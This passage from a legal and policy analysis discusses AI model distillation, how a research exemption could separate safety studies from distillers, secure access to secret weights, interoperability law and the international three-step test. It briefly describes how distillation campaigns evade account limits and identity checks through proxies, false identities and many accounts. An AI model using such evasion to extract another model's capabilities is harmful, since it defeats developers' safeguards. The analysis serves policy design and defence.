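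CNAS also cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI, a research group, thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model. The exchanges were split very unequally among the companies. An equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large as R1's dataset, but if DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of average length, they would contain only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens.

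Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, cites DeepSeek as a reason for doubt, because its models were among China's strongest even though it had sent Claude far fewer queries than the other two companies. That argument weakened in September, when Anthropic reported over 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some were requests from DeepSeek's own customers that the company secretly passed to Claude, so not all of the exchanges may have become training data.

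Researchers also disagree about how much distillation helps. IAPS warns that a stronger model's outputs don't always improve a weaker one, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. CNAS replies that developers can use the stronger model to grade those answers.

A drafter can exclude competing products from the exemption without resolving this dispute, because few safety studies need to build a competing product. The dispute matters more for restrictions that would stop useful research. Sokhansanj wants CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to measure how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities before lawmakers consider stronger measures.

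### Why counting queries catches the wrong people

The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. Project A's 20,000 queries from one account are about 30 times that average, but only one eight-hundredth of the campaigns' total. A per-account cap would therefore stop Project A before it stopped a typical distiller's account.

Some users sent more queries than average. Anthropic attributes Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges to "hundreds" of accounts, so even if there were 999 of them, they sent an average of about 3,400 queries each. The September figures also vary widely, and the averages below are approximate.

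| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Project A's 20,000 compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | 30 times |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 23 times |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 360 times |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 7 times |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 75 times |

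A daily limit has the same problem. If a developer allowed 100 queries a day, Project A would take 200 days. Alibaba could still send 3 million queries a day with 30,000 accounts, not many more than the three companies used in the February campaigns.

A cap on the total number of outputs would be harder to evade if developers could link the accounts, but even a small set of outputs can teach a model something valuable. In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues reported in *s1* that they had fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Project A collects twenty times as many outputs. But the researchers started with a capable model and improved a narrow set of skills, so *s1* does not show that 1,000 examples can reproduce a frontier model.

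Newer evidence is less precise. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but the smallest campaign with a published total had over 400,000. A legislature therefore has no good basis for choosing a limit on exchanges that would stop distillers and still allow research.

CNAS groups the signs of distillation that developers can look for into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who is asking, where the connection comes from, and how the account behaves over time. Project A's prompts and query volume look suspicious, but the team can use its real name and its university's network. Large distillation campaigns usually have to disguise who they are and where they connect from. An exemption should therefore give more weight to identity and network evidence than to the number of queries.

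### When developers secretly change their answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. Toner warned that many defenses against distillation would also flag legitimate users, and a researcher flagged by mistake might never discover that her data was wrong.

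Suppose 200 of Project A's 20,000 answers would have been dangerous, a rate of 1%. If the developer altered a random half of the answers to make them harmless, the team would report a rate of about 0.5%. Similar alterations might lead Project C's team to conclude wrongly that a trait does not pass from one model to another.

Openly blocking a query does less damage than secretly altering the answer, because the team can report that the answer is missing. If developers secretly alter answers, the law should make them tell a genuine research team afterwards which ones they changed. A research plan held by an independent body, as suggested earlier, could prove that the team was genuine.

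### Conditions that stop distillers and the research they block

Definitions of harmful distillation often depend on what the developer permits. CNAS's definition includes getting around contractual controls, and IAPS's depends on breaking the terms of service. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, contrasts the harmful kind with "authorized distillation". None of these definitions clearly covers research that a developer has not approved, although Toner testified that academics commonly distill commercial models and that most people accept this if the academics aren't building a competitor. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that the phrase "distillation attack" will discredit a technique that academic research needs.

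Anthropic's own September definition is more useful to researchers. It refers to an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's capabilities into another model without authorization. Project C is neither covert nor industrial in scale. An exemption can't rely on scale alone, for the reasons above, but it can consider both secrecy and what happens to the outputs.

The table compares the conditions that a legislature might add.

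| Condition | Effect on a distiller | Research it could block | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research purpose only | Easy to lie about, but gives a court grounds to act | A test whose results also help to build a safety filter | Judge purpose by how the team used the outputs |
| No deployment or sale of the resulting model | Removes most of the profit | A safety filter trained on outputs | Allow filters that only detect unsafe content |
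| Registration | Creates a written record | Unplanned tests like Southen's | Require it only for training on outputs |
| Query logs | Make it harder to change the story later | Little, though logs may contain personal data | Keep them private unless there is a dispute |
| Deletion of outputs | Little, because a trained model keeps what it learned | Replication | Store outputs in a restricted archive |
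| Identity checks | Make thousands of accounts more expensive | Anonymous tests, and tests the developer should not recognize | Let a university or another trusted body confirm identity |
| Loss of protection for fraud | Excludes account farms and stolen cards | Tests under a false name, if "fraud" is too broad | List the kinds of fraud that count |

The ban on deployment or sale does the most good for the least harm. Projects A, B and D don't need to release a new model, and Project C can answer its question with a student model that stays in the laboratory. The ban also has to cover the outputs. Otherwise, a company could let a university collect them and then train its own model on them, much as SenseTime allegedly bought its transcripts from data vendors.

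Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail. These checks offer limited protection because the proxy services already use false identities and other people's credentials. A developer could instead limit access to customers it chooses. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are closed to the general public. But this approach would also exclude every researcher the developer did not invite.

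### Studying secret weights without handing them over

The conditions above mostly work after the fact, through records and lawsuits, which is too late once someone has copied the weights. Researchers who get access to secret weights, by agreement or under an access law, should therefore study them on secure computers.

RAND, an American research organization, published a scale of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A developer at each level can probably stop the attackers listed for that level:

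1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal groups and insiders
4. leading state hacking organizations in their routine operations
5. the most capable of those organizations in their highest-priority operations

Most university laboratories would probably struggle to get beyond the second level. If a developer at level four sent them its weights, thieves could attack the universities instead. The risk also grows with the number of laboratories. If each had a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten laboratories and 39% with fifty.

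Thieves attack developers' partners. Toner mentions that in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. A leading model's weights are roughly that size.

A secure room is one of several ways researchers can study weights without receiving a copy. They work there on computers with no internet connection, and staff check what they take out. Of these options, it gives researchers the most freedom during the visit, but they have to travel, and it may not suit a project that needs months of experiments.

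With remote execution, the team writes its own analysis program and sends it to a server that holds the weights. The server runs the program in isolation and returns only permitted results. Project B's team could run its analysis this way, as the last section proposed.

Limiting how much data can leave the server slows weight theft. If the weights took up three terabytes and a project could export one gigabyte a day, copying them would take more than eight years. The project could still export 50,000 sets of activations a day, with 10,000 numbers in each set and two bytes per number. The server's operator would also have to stop users from combining their allowances.

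But an export limit protects only secrets that take up a lot of data, such as model weights. Toner points out that an important training technique may fit into a single sentence, so the developer would still need confidentiality rules and a review of anything that could reveal such a technique. The reviewer should be able to remove secrets but not findings the developer dislikes.

Structured access is narrower. The developer provides approved operations, such as reading the activations in one layer or fine-tuning on a small dataset, and may give trusted users more. This is easier to monitor and may be enough to repeat a known experiment, but it has the same drawback for new research as a list of approved experiments.

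### Research on weights that have already leaked

Vetting researchers does not guarantee that weights stay secret. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked some websites to take copies down, but other copies kept circulating.

Suppose a closed frontier model leaked in the same way. Independent researchers would have good reason to study it, since criminals could already be removing its safeguards. Project B's team could also examine a model whose developer had refused to cooperate. But anyone who uses a trade secret they know was stolen may be liable, and a court could take years to decide whether the leak had ended the secrecy. Of the laws discussed earlier, American chip law lets people analyze a chip regardless of how they got it, whereas the exemption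 for encryption research requires a lawful copy.

The main objection to protecting this research is that it could encourage theft. A laboratory that could legally study any stolen model might pay for one, or let thieves know it was interested. This risk is serious when a few people are trading a copy privately. It is much smaller when anyone can download the file for free, because one more researcher adds little demand and gives thieves no new benefit.

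The exemption should therefore cover a leaked copy only once it is freely available to the public, and only for people who had no part in the leak. They should not share the copy, though researchers replicating a study could share a model that its developer had released. An investigator who needs to examine a privately traded copy should work with the developer or a government agency. Researchers should also be careful with results from a leaked copy, since someone may have altered the file before posting it.

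### A clause that limits the exemption

A legislature could add the following limits to the permission for research:

1. A person may study a model through its outputs, and may train another model on them for that study.
2. This exemption does not cover using the outputs, recovered parameters or trained model to build, improve or run any model or product outside the study. A filter that only detects unsafe content is allowed.
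3. Before training on outputs, a team must deposit a dated plan with an independent registry and name its sponsors. It must keep a log of its queries and of everyone who receives the outputs. Other teams may register voluntarily.
4. A person loses protection by using stolen credentials or payment details, reselling access, hiding a sponsor, or splitting work among accounts to conceal its scale. A false name used only to prevent special treatment does not have this effect.
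5. A provider may charge its usual prices and apply its usual speed limits, but the number of queries alone does not prove bad faith. If it secretly altered any answers, it must identify them when a team with a registered plan asks after the test.
6. A team may publish its findings and test outputs. It may share outputs collected for training, and any model trained on them, only with people who accept these conditions.
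7. This exemption gives no right to obtain secret weights. A person may study a leaked copy if anyone can already download it without payment or invitation, but only if that person had no part in the leak and does not pass the copy on.

Paragraph 6 would not stop a team from publishing thousands of programming answers as "test outputs" that a rival could then train on. Requiring the developer's permission to publish would prevent this, but it would also let developers suppress bad results. Courts could instead treat the publication as disguised distillation if the test did not need so many answers.

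The disguised distiller in the next table is a company that funds a university laboratory. The laboratory opens one account in its own name, registers a study of how models explain computer code, and collects 50,000 answers. It then secretly gives the answers to the company's engineers.

| Project | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Protected | A large number of queries is not proof of bad faith |
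| B, on an openly released model | Protected by the main exemption | The weights are not secret |
| B, on a closed model | No right to the weights | The team needs the developer's agreement or an access law |
| B, on a leaked model | Protected if the copy is freely available | The team had no part in the leak and does not share the copy |
| C | Protected | The team registers its plan and uses the student model only for the study |
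| D | Protected | The team uses the recovered information only to measure the leak |
| Disguised distiller | Loses protection | The company uses the outputs to improve its own model |

The distiller would pass every check at the start, because its account is genuine and its query volume resembles Project C's. The developer might become suspicious if the company's next model suddenly improved at the same tasks. A court could then compare the registered plan with the query log and ask who had received the answers. If it found that the company had used them, the laboratory would lose the exemption and the developer could sue.

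By then the company would already have the 50,000 answers, and a lawsuit might not reach a company in China. But the company would need about 3,000 such laboratories to match Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, and each would have to file a plausible plan. Requiring laboratories to name their sponsors also makes the disguise riskier, because a laboratory that left the company out of its plan would lose protection for that omission, even if nobody could prove where the answers had gone.

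## Deciding whether interoperability needs an exemption

Interoperability is a weaker reason for an exemption than research, because other software can usually work with an AI model through a published interface, without access to the weights. The main exception is openly released models, which people often have to copy and alter to use with other tools. Training an imitation of a model is not interoperability, although a replacement model may have to work with the prompts and tools that customers already use.

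### What the law lets software makers do

The Software Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive 2009/24/EC*, 2009) defines programs as interoperable if they can exchange information and use what they receive. Two word processors meet this definition if each can open and edit the other's files. To write the second one, an engineer has to know how the first organizes its files, which the first program's maker may not have published.

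She can start by running the program and watching what it does. If that isn't enough, as Weston (2012), in *Software Interfaces*, explains, the Directive has a further exception for decompilation, which means turning a program's machine code back into something a person can read. Decompiling copies the code, so Article 6 allows it only on these conditions:

- The engineer has a right to use a copy of the program, or works for someone who does.
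- She can't get the information in any other way, and it isn't already readily available.
- She decompiles only the parts she needs for interoperability.

She may use what she learns only to make her own, independently created program interoperable, and may share it only if interoperability requires it. Her program must not be substantially similar in expression to the original, but it may do the same job and compete with it. A contract can't take this right away. People may also decompile for some other reasons. IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program* (2022) reports a ruling that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, including by disabling a function.

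In the United States, Section 1201(f) lets people bypass a digital lock for a similar purpose. Digital Law Online quotes its conditions, which closely resemble those in Article 6. The information must be necessary for an independently created program to work with other programs, it must not have been readily available, and the analysis must not infringe copyright.

The exemption may not protect someone who builds a substitute. Blizzard's computer games connected players through its Battle.net servers. Volunteers worked out how the games communicated with the servers and wrote a free replacement, bnetd, which did not check whether a player's copy was genuine. The trial judge rejected their Section 1201(f) defense, partly because bnetd was meant as an alternative to Battle.net. CCIA (2005), a technology trade group, argued on appeal that an independently created program can qualify for the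 exemption even if it performs the same functions. The volunteers lost the appeal, *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), because bnetd let people play pirated copies.

Copyright owners have also sued makers of compatible products under Section 1201. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes lawsuits over garage door openers and toner cartridges, which raised fears that copyright owners could control ordinary consumer goods. Appeals courts sided with the makers in 2004.

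The leading American case on copying an interface is *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, which names each function and sets out how to call it, so that Java programmers could write Android apps with familiar commands. It wrote its own code to carry out the functions. The Supreme Court assumed that copyright protected the copied lines but held, by six votes to two, that the copying was fair use. The lines made up 0.4% of the Java interface's code, and much of their value came from the time programmers had spent learning them. Android and ordinary Java programs were largely incompatible, so the decision protects the reuse of a familiar interface even when two systems can't work together.

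According to Project DISCO, a blog run by CCIA, the Copyright Office concluded that copying code to reverse engineer it and make interoperable products is usually fair use. But fair use applies only to copyright, so a statute that created a separate right in model weights would need its own exemption for interoperability.

### Six meanings for trained models

People use "interoperability" for at least six things that an AI model might do.

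| Meaning | Example | Does anyone need the weights? | Is a published interface enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible programming interfaces | An app sends the same requests to two developers' models | No | Yes |
| File formats for weights | A laboratory converts a downloaded model to run in different software | Yes | No, though a published format helps |
| Adapters and fine-tuned add-ons | A hospital adds a small file that improves medical summaries | Yes, unless the developer offers fine-tuning | Only with a fine-tuning service |
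| Protocols between agents and tools | An assistant reads a calendar | No | Yes |
| Moving a user's history | A customer takes saved conversations to another assistant | No | Yes, with a way to export the data |
| Exchanging internal representations | One model passes activations directly to another | Yes, in most cases | Only if it lets outsiders read and insert activations |

Programming interfaces and tool protocols are the easiest cases because developers want people to use them. Many hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so an app's owner can switch services by changing little more than the address, access key and model name. Nobody has to reverse engineer that format or the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and which gives models a common way to connect to databases and other tools.

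Transferring a user's history to a new assistant is mainly a question of data rights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a portable copy of personal data they have provided, which should include what they typed. The copy might not include conclusions an assistant has drawn about them, although those could be the most useful part for a new assistant.

File formats are harder because converting a model copies all of it. Many people also compress models to fit cheaper hardware, which changes the stored form of nearly every number. Going from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to about 35. If a new law copied Article 6's limit to the necessary parts of a program, a developer could argue that the law never allows anyone to process the whole file. Project B's team might then be allowed to study an open model but be unable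 to load it into its own software.

An adapter contains much less. Suppose one layer of a model uses a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix **W**, which has about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter leaves **W** unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, **BA**. If **B** has 16 columns and **A** has 16 rows, the adapter stores only 131,072 numbers for that layer, less than 1% of the number in **W**. The adapter doesn't contain the original weights, but it is useless without them, and whoever trained it had to run the original model. A broadly written right could treat the adapter as a modified copy, which would let model developers control add-ons the way the printer company tried to control toner cartridges.

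Models can also exchange activations instead of text, but this is mostly done in research. Two models usually represent the same idea with different numbers, so researchers have to train a translator between them. Project D might reveal the width of a closed model, but that would not help anyone send it activations if its interface accepts only text.

### Why an imitation is not interoperable

A model trained on the outputs of a rival company's model isn't interoperable with it under the Directive's definition, even if the two answer in the same way. They exchange nothing once training ends, and the new model would keep working if the original shut down. Even during training, only the new model uses the other's answers, so the use isn't mutual. Project C's student model doesn't meet the definition either, so the project has to rely on the research exemption.

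Article 6 would also exclude most imitations, because they are not created independently and the developer has already published the information other programs need in order to connect. But a legislature should not copy the Directive's rule about similar expression. A distiller could pass that test as easily as the chip law's originality test, since the new model's weights would be different numbers from the original's.

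Some products replace a program and also work with what people built for it. World Programming wrote a substitute for SAS's software that could run scripts customers had already written in the SAS language. The CJEU noted that World Programming did this without access to SAS's source code. bnetd replaced Blizzard's servers but had to communicate with Blizzard's games.

A business that switches AI models needs the new one to work with its existing prompts and tools. Suppose a company has written 300 prompts and built ten tools around one model. The replacement has to accept the same requests and send commands the tools can process. The company should be able to arrange both using published documentation. It also wants good answers to its prompts, but no interface can guarantee them, because people often adjust prompts to the quirks of a particular model.

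The company could run all 300 prompts on both models, compare the answers and rewrite the prompts that fail. This uses the old model's outputs without training anything on them. The new model's developer might prefer to collect a million answers from the old model and train the new model to match them. That would make switching easier, but it would also transfer abilities unrelated to compatibility, and no one could separate the two effects afterwards.

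A legislature could therefore let customers use a model's outputs to test and adjust their prompts and tools, but not let suppliers train a replacement on those outputs, even for interoperability. The drawback is that some customers would have to rewrite prompts that such a replacement would have handled well.

### Interoperability through competition law

An exemption lets people find out how to connect to a product, but it does not make the owner cooperate. Competition law sometimes requires that cooperation. The Software Directive keeps competition rules in force when a dominant supplier refuses to disclose information necessary for interoperability, and a law on model weights should do the same.

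In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that a dominant company may break competition law by refusing to make its platform work with another company's app. The case concerned Android Auto, Google's system for using apps in cars. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) explains that the company can justify a refusal if it has no template for that kind of app and opening the platform would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, according to Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025), it may have to develop the missing technical information for appropriate payment.

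The European Commission has since applied this reasoning to AI assistants. In October 2025, Meta banned rival general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp. It let them back in March 2026 for a fee of €0.049 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. An assistant that sent one user 20 messages a day would owe Meta about €1 to €2.65 a day. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission concluded that the fee appeared equivalent to a ban and ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues.

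Before Android Auto, a rival usually had to prove that the infrastructure was indispensable to it. Schrepel (2026) explains in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* that the Commission dropped this requirement because Meta had built the interface for other companies and already let them use it. The same argument could apply to a dominant model developer that closed a public interface to its competitors. It would be much weaker for weights that the developer had never shared.

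The Digital Markets Act (DMA) works differently, because it imposes duties on the largest platforms in advance. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must open 11 Android features to competing AI services. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists what users will be able to do with a rival assistant, such as wake it by voice or have it carry out tasks in other apps. Google must provide this access for free, document how it works and let developers test it. The deadline for most features is August 1, 2027.

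The decision also covers Gemini Nano, a Google model that runs on the phone. Rival services will be able to call it with the same performance as Google's own services, but the description of the measure doesn't mention inspecting the model's weights. Even a strong interoperability duty may therefore give outsiders only black-box access, which would not help Project B.

A second decision issued that day requires Google to share anonymized search data with rival search engines. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), chatbots that offer search can also receive the data, for a price set by a formula. This goes beyond interoperability because it gives competitors material to improve a substitute. The EU required this through a specific order with privacy safeguards, which is a better model than a vague exemption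 that lets competitors take what they want.

Google has challenged the orders in court, citing privacy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026). Under EU law, an order stays in force during a challenge unless a court suspends it.

American antitrust law is less helpful, because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist usually has no duty to assist its competitors. None of these routes can replace a research exemption. They mainly serve businesses that want to reach customers, whereas Southen was not trying to offer a rival image generator through Midjourney.

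### Choosing among an exemption, no exemption and a duty to publish

The case against an interoperability exemption is persuasive for hosted models but less so for downloaded ones. The argument is that people rarely need an exemption, because developers publish their programming interfaces and most open licenses already allow conversion and adapters. An exemption would also give distillers another excuse, since they could describe any imitation as a "drop-in replacement". For downloaded models, however, a new exclusive right could let a developer forbid conversions and add-ons that people make freely today.

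Supporters of a duty to publish interfaces can reply that permission is useless if the necessary information is on the developer's servers. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that rival AI services need access to phone operating systems equivalent to that of the companies that own those systems, and that ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. The WhatsApp order came less than eight months after the original ban, but it is only temporary.

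Two American think tanks opposed the draft Android measures. ITIF (2026) objected that rivals would free-ride on Google's AI models, which would discourage innovation. ICLE argued that the measures would help the market leader, ChatGPT, which had about 70% of chatbot use in the EU in April 2026. It also warned that outside assistants could misuse access to microphones, screens and other apps.

The objection about free riding is stronger when the developer has to run the model. Publishing a request format costs little, and Gemini Nano runs on the customer's own phone, but every query to a hosted model uses the developer's computers. A rule that requires a developer to publish an interface should therefore let it charge its normal price for using the model.

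The final Android decision partly addresses the security objection by letting Google require assistants to obtain certification before they use five sensitive features, including the one that controls other apps. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that Google, or a body that Google approves, will decide whether its competitors qualify. It also criticizes the Commission for replacing some requirements to provide specific programming interfaces with more general duties to achieve a result. Outsiders can test a documented interface more easily than they can check compliance with a general duty. A publication duty for AI developers should therefore name the interface, and someone other than the developer should certify the developer's rivals.

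Such a duty makes sense only for developers with enough market power to shut competitors out, and it belongs in competition law. In a paper published by the European Commission, an expert group already sees assistants, chatbots and hosted models as increasingly important gateways between businesses and their customers. A small developer that keeps an experimental interface private does much less harm to competition.

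The strongest case for an exemption is a narrow one for people who already have a lawful copy of a model. A legislature that creates a right in weights could write:

1. The right does not cover programming interfaces, request formats, file formats or tool protocols.
2. A person entitled to use a copy of a model may copy, convert and modify it as far as necessary to make it work with other software, hardware or add-ons.
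3. An adapter that does not contain the original weights is not a copy of the model.
4. Nothing in this section permits a person to train a separate model on the original model's outputs.

Paragraph 1 excludes interfaces from the right, so nobody has to meet the conditions of an exemption to use them. Paragraph 2 omits Article 6's limit to the necessary parts because a conversion has to process the whole file. It also names models because Section 1201(f) covers only computer programs, and a court might decide that weights are not a program. If a developer encrypted the model on a customer's phone, the legislature would also need to permit bypassing the encryption for the same purpose.

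## Checking an exemption against the international three-step test

Treaties limit the exceptions a state may make to some intellectual property rights, but probably not to a new right in model weights that the state creates itself. The usual limit is the three-step test, which requires that an exception cover only special cases, not conflict with the owner's normal ways of earning money from the work, and not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. An exemption for testing hosted models should meet these conditions easily, but a duty to give researchers access to secret weights needs much more careful wording.

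### Four versions of the test

The test was added to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, in 1967. TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that binds every member of the World Trade Organization, adapted it for other rights, including patents. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 repeats it for digital uses.

| Provision | Rights it limits | First step | Second step | Third step |
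|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berne Convention, Article 9(2) | Copying of literary and artistic works | "Certain special cases" | No conflict with normal exploitation | No unreasonable prejudice to the author's legitimate interests |
| TRIPS, Article 13 | Exclusive rights in copyright | The same | The same | The same, but for the "right holder" |
| TRIPS, Article 30 | Patents | "Limited exceptions" | No unreasonable conflict with normal exploitation | The same, but for the patent owner, and taking account of third parties' legitimate interests |
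| WIPO Copyright Treaty, Article 10 | The treaty's own rights and those in the Berne Convention | "Certain special cases" | No conflict with normal exploitation | The same as in the Berne Convention |

The patent version of the test is the most lenient. It allows some conflict with normal exploitation, and it expressly mentions people other than the patent owner, such as the public that a safety test protects.

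The committee that drafted the Berne version illustrated the steps with photocopying. Making a very large number of copies conflicts with normal exploitation, so a state cannot allow it. A state may let companies make a fairly large number if its law requires fair payment. It may allow a few copies without payment, particularly for individual or scientific use.

### Which rights the test covers

TRIPS requires copyright protection for computer programs, so an exemption that lets researchers copy a developer's code has to satisfy the three-step test in Article 13. The agreement does not mention model weights, and it excludes procedures and methods of operation from copyright. A state that treats weights as a program would have to apply the test to them, but other states probably have no duty to protect weights by copyright.

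Patent exemptions must satisfy Article 30 and a separate rule against discriminating between fields of technology. The WTO panel in *Canada* (2000) held that this rule also covers exceptions, but accepted that a state may make a genuine exception for a problem that arises only with certain products. An exemption for testing "any product" whose safety is in question would be less likely to break the rule than one that named only AI patents.

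Trade secrets have no three-step test. Article 39 of TRIPS requires states to let owners stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing secret information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Under a footnote, this covers breach of contract. Project D could therefore have a problem if it breaks a valid contractual ban on extraction, but if a law voids the ban, there is no term to breach. Article 39 also protects only information that is still secret, so it should not prevent research on a leaked model that anyone can download.

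No treaty clearly requires a separate right in weights, so a legislature can decline to create one or create it with a large research exemption. The EU's database right is an example of a right that states can design largely for themselves. A treaty can even require a research exemption. For chip designs, TRIPS requires states to allow the kind of copying for analysis that American chip law permits, without applying a three-step test.

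But a state can't avoid the test just by renaming an existing right. If its "model right" replaced copyright in the software that runs a model, Article 13 would still apply to the software.

### Trade agreements and investment treaties

Later trade agreements could restrict an access duty more than TRIPS does. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, as it took effect in 2020, bars each country from demanding source code, or algorithms expressed in that code, from another member's companies as a condition of selling their software. Regulators may still require access for a specific investigation or examination if they protect the code from unauthorized disclosure.

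Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, but Project B may need some of the code that runs the model. If Canada made American developers open their code to academics before selling a model there, the United States could object. A Canadian regulator that examined a particular model would have a much better defense. The rule would not affect an American law that applied only to American developers.

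Investment treaties are different because many let a foreign company bring a claim directly against a government. They often count intellectual property as an investment, so a developer could argue that an exemption expropriated its investment or treated it unfairly. Many recent treaties exclude limits on intellectual property from their expropriation rules if the limits comply with TRIPS, so a tribunal may still need to consider the three-step test.

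The timing of the exemption also matters. In *Eli Lilly v. Canada* (2017), a drug company claimed compensation because Canadian courts had invalidated two of its patents. The tribunal rejected the claim, finding that the company had not proved a dramatic change in Canadian law. A developer would have an even weaker claim if the exemption was part of the new right from the start, but a stronger one if a legislature granted an unlimited right and cut it back after the developer had invested, much as in American takings law.

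### Canada's exceptions for generic drugs

The European Communities challenged two Canadian exceptions in the patent dispute. One was a Bolar exemption, which covers testing for regulatory approval. The other let generic drug companies make and store a patented drug during the last six months of the patent, to sell after the patent expired.

The panel rejected stockpiling at the first step. It read "limited" to mean that an exception may reduce the owner's legal rights only slightly, whatever the financial effect. Six months is only 2.5% of a 20-year patent, but a rival could make as much of the drug as it liked during that time, so the patent owner had no right left to stop production.

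The exemption for regulatory testing passed because it allowed only what the approval process required. The test batches could be large, as long as nobody used the resulting products commercially. Canada assured the panel that companies could not sell those products even after the patent expired.

At the second step, the WTO panel considered how patent owners normally profit from their inventions. Generic companies needed three to six and a half years to develop their versions and get them approved. If they could not start until the patent expired, the owner would gain extra years without competition. The panel did not consider this gain normal, because it came from an accidental combination of patent law and drug regulation, and most patent owners have no chance to get it.

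Patent owners also complained of unfairness, which the panel considered at the third step. Development and approval took about 8 to 12 years of their patents' life, and they argued that rivals should not avoid a similar delay. The panel defined a legitimate interest as one that public policy or other social norms support. Governments disagreed about whether to compensate patent owners for the delay, and the panel declined to settle that political dispute.

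The panel also mentioned the common exception for scientific experiments to illustrate legitimate interests, but did not decide whether that exception complies with TRIPS. A drafter can therefore rely on the ruling more confidently for tests that a regulator needs than for open-ended research. The ruling also supports tests for foreign regulators, since Canada's exception covered them.

### Free music in American restaurants

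The WTO dispute *United States* (2000) concerned Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act, which let businesses play radio and television broadcasts without paying for the music. The "business" exemption covered bars and restaurants under 3,750 square feet, shops under 2,000 square feet, and larger premises with limited equipment. The "homestyle" exemption covered places that used a single receiver of a kind common in private homes. By then, both sides agreed that it covered only music from dramatic works such as operas.

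The business exemption failed all three steps, and the homestyle exemption passed all three.

| Step | What the panel asked | Business exemption | Homestyle exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special cases | Is the exception clearly defined and narrow? | Covered about 70% of restaurants, 73% of bars and 45% of shops | 16% of restaurants, 13.5% of bars and 18% of shops were small enough |
| Normal exploitation | Does it compete with ways in which owners earn, or are likely to earn, significant income? | Removed a major potential source of royalties | Owners did not normally license broadcasts of dramatic works to these businesses |
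| Legitimate interests | Could it cause an unreasonable loss of income? | The United States failed to prove that it would not | No persuasive evidence of significant losses |

The panel did not require the United States to show that either exemption had a good public purpose. This helps a legislature that wants to protect unusual research, but it also means that an exemption that covers too many people fails the test even if its purpose is good.

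The European Communities estimated the losses at $53.65 million a year for all copyright owners. The United States counted only European owners and estimated their losses from the two largest royalty-collecting societies at about $416,000 to $708,000. If European owners received 8% of the money, which is close to some of the estimates in the case, their share of the European figure would be about $4.3 million, still at least six times the American estimate.

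Much of the difference between the two sides' figures arose because the United States started from royalties that restaurants had actually paid, whereas the European Communities assumed that every eligible business that played the radio would pay. The panel chose neither figure, but it did count potential losses, such as those from a restaurant that might switch from paid CDs to the radio because the radio was free. The panel also refused to excuse an exception just because the right was new and its owners had not yet begun to collect money.

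Losing the case did not force the United States to repeal the exemption. According to the US Trade Representative's page *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*, arbitrators valued Europe's loss at $1.1 million a year. The United States then paid $3.3 million under a three-year arrangement that ended in December 2004. The American government was still filing status reports in July 2021, one of which is the WTO's *United States* (2021). The practical risk for a legislature is therefore a dispute with another government, possibly followed by payments or trade retaliation. A WTO ruling would not by itself make an American researcher's work illegal.

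### Whether the steps are separate

Both panels treated the steps as cumulative, so an exception that failed any one step failed the whole test. Dinwoodie, an American law professor, welcomed the music ruling as a strong and appropriate endorsement of copyright owners' rights.

Other scholars thought this reading left too little room for the public interest. *Balance in the three-step test* (2008) reports that the organizers of a joint project by the Max Planck Institute and Queen Mary, University of London, objected that the music panel had focused on economics. The project produced the Munich declaration, *A Balanced Interpretation of the “Three-Step Test” in Copyright Law* (Geiger, Hilty and colleagues, 2008). Its signatories wanted judges to assess the three steps together. They also argued that an exception based on "important competing considerations" does not conflict with normal exploitation,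 particularly if the owner receives adequate compensation, which may be below the market price.

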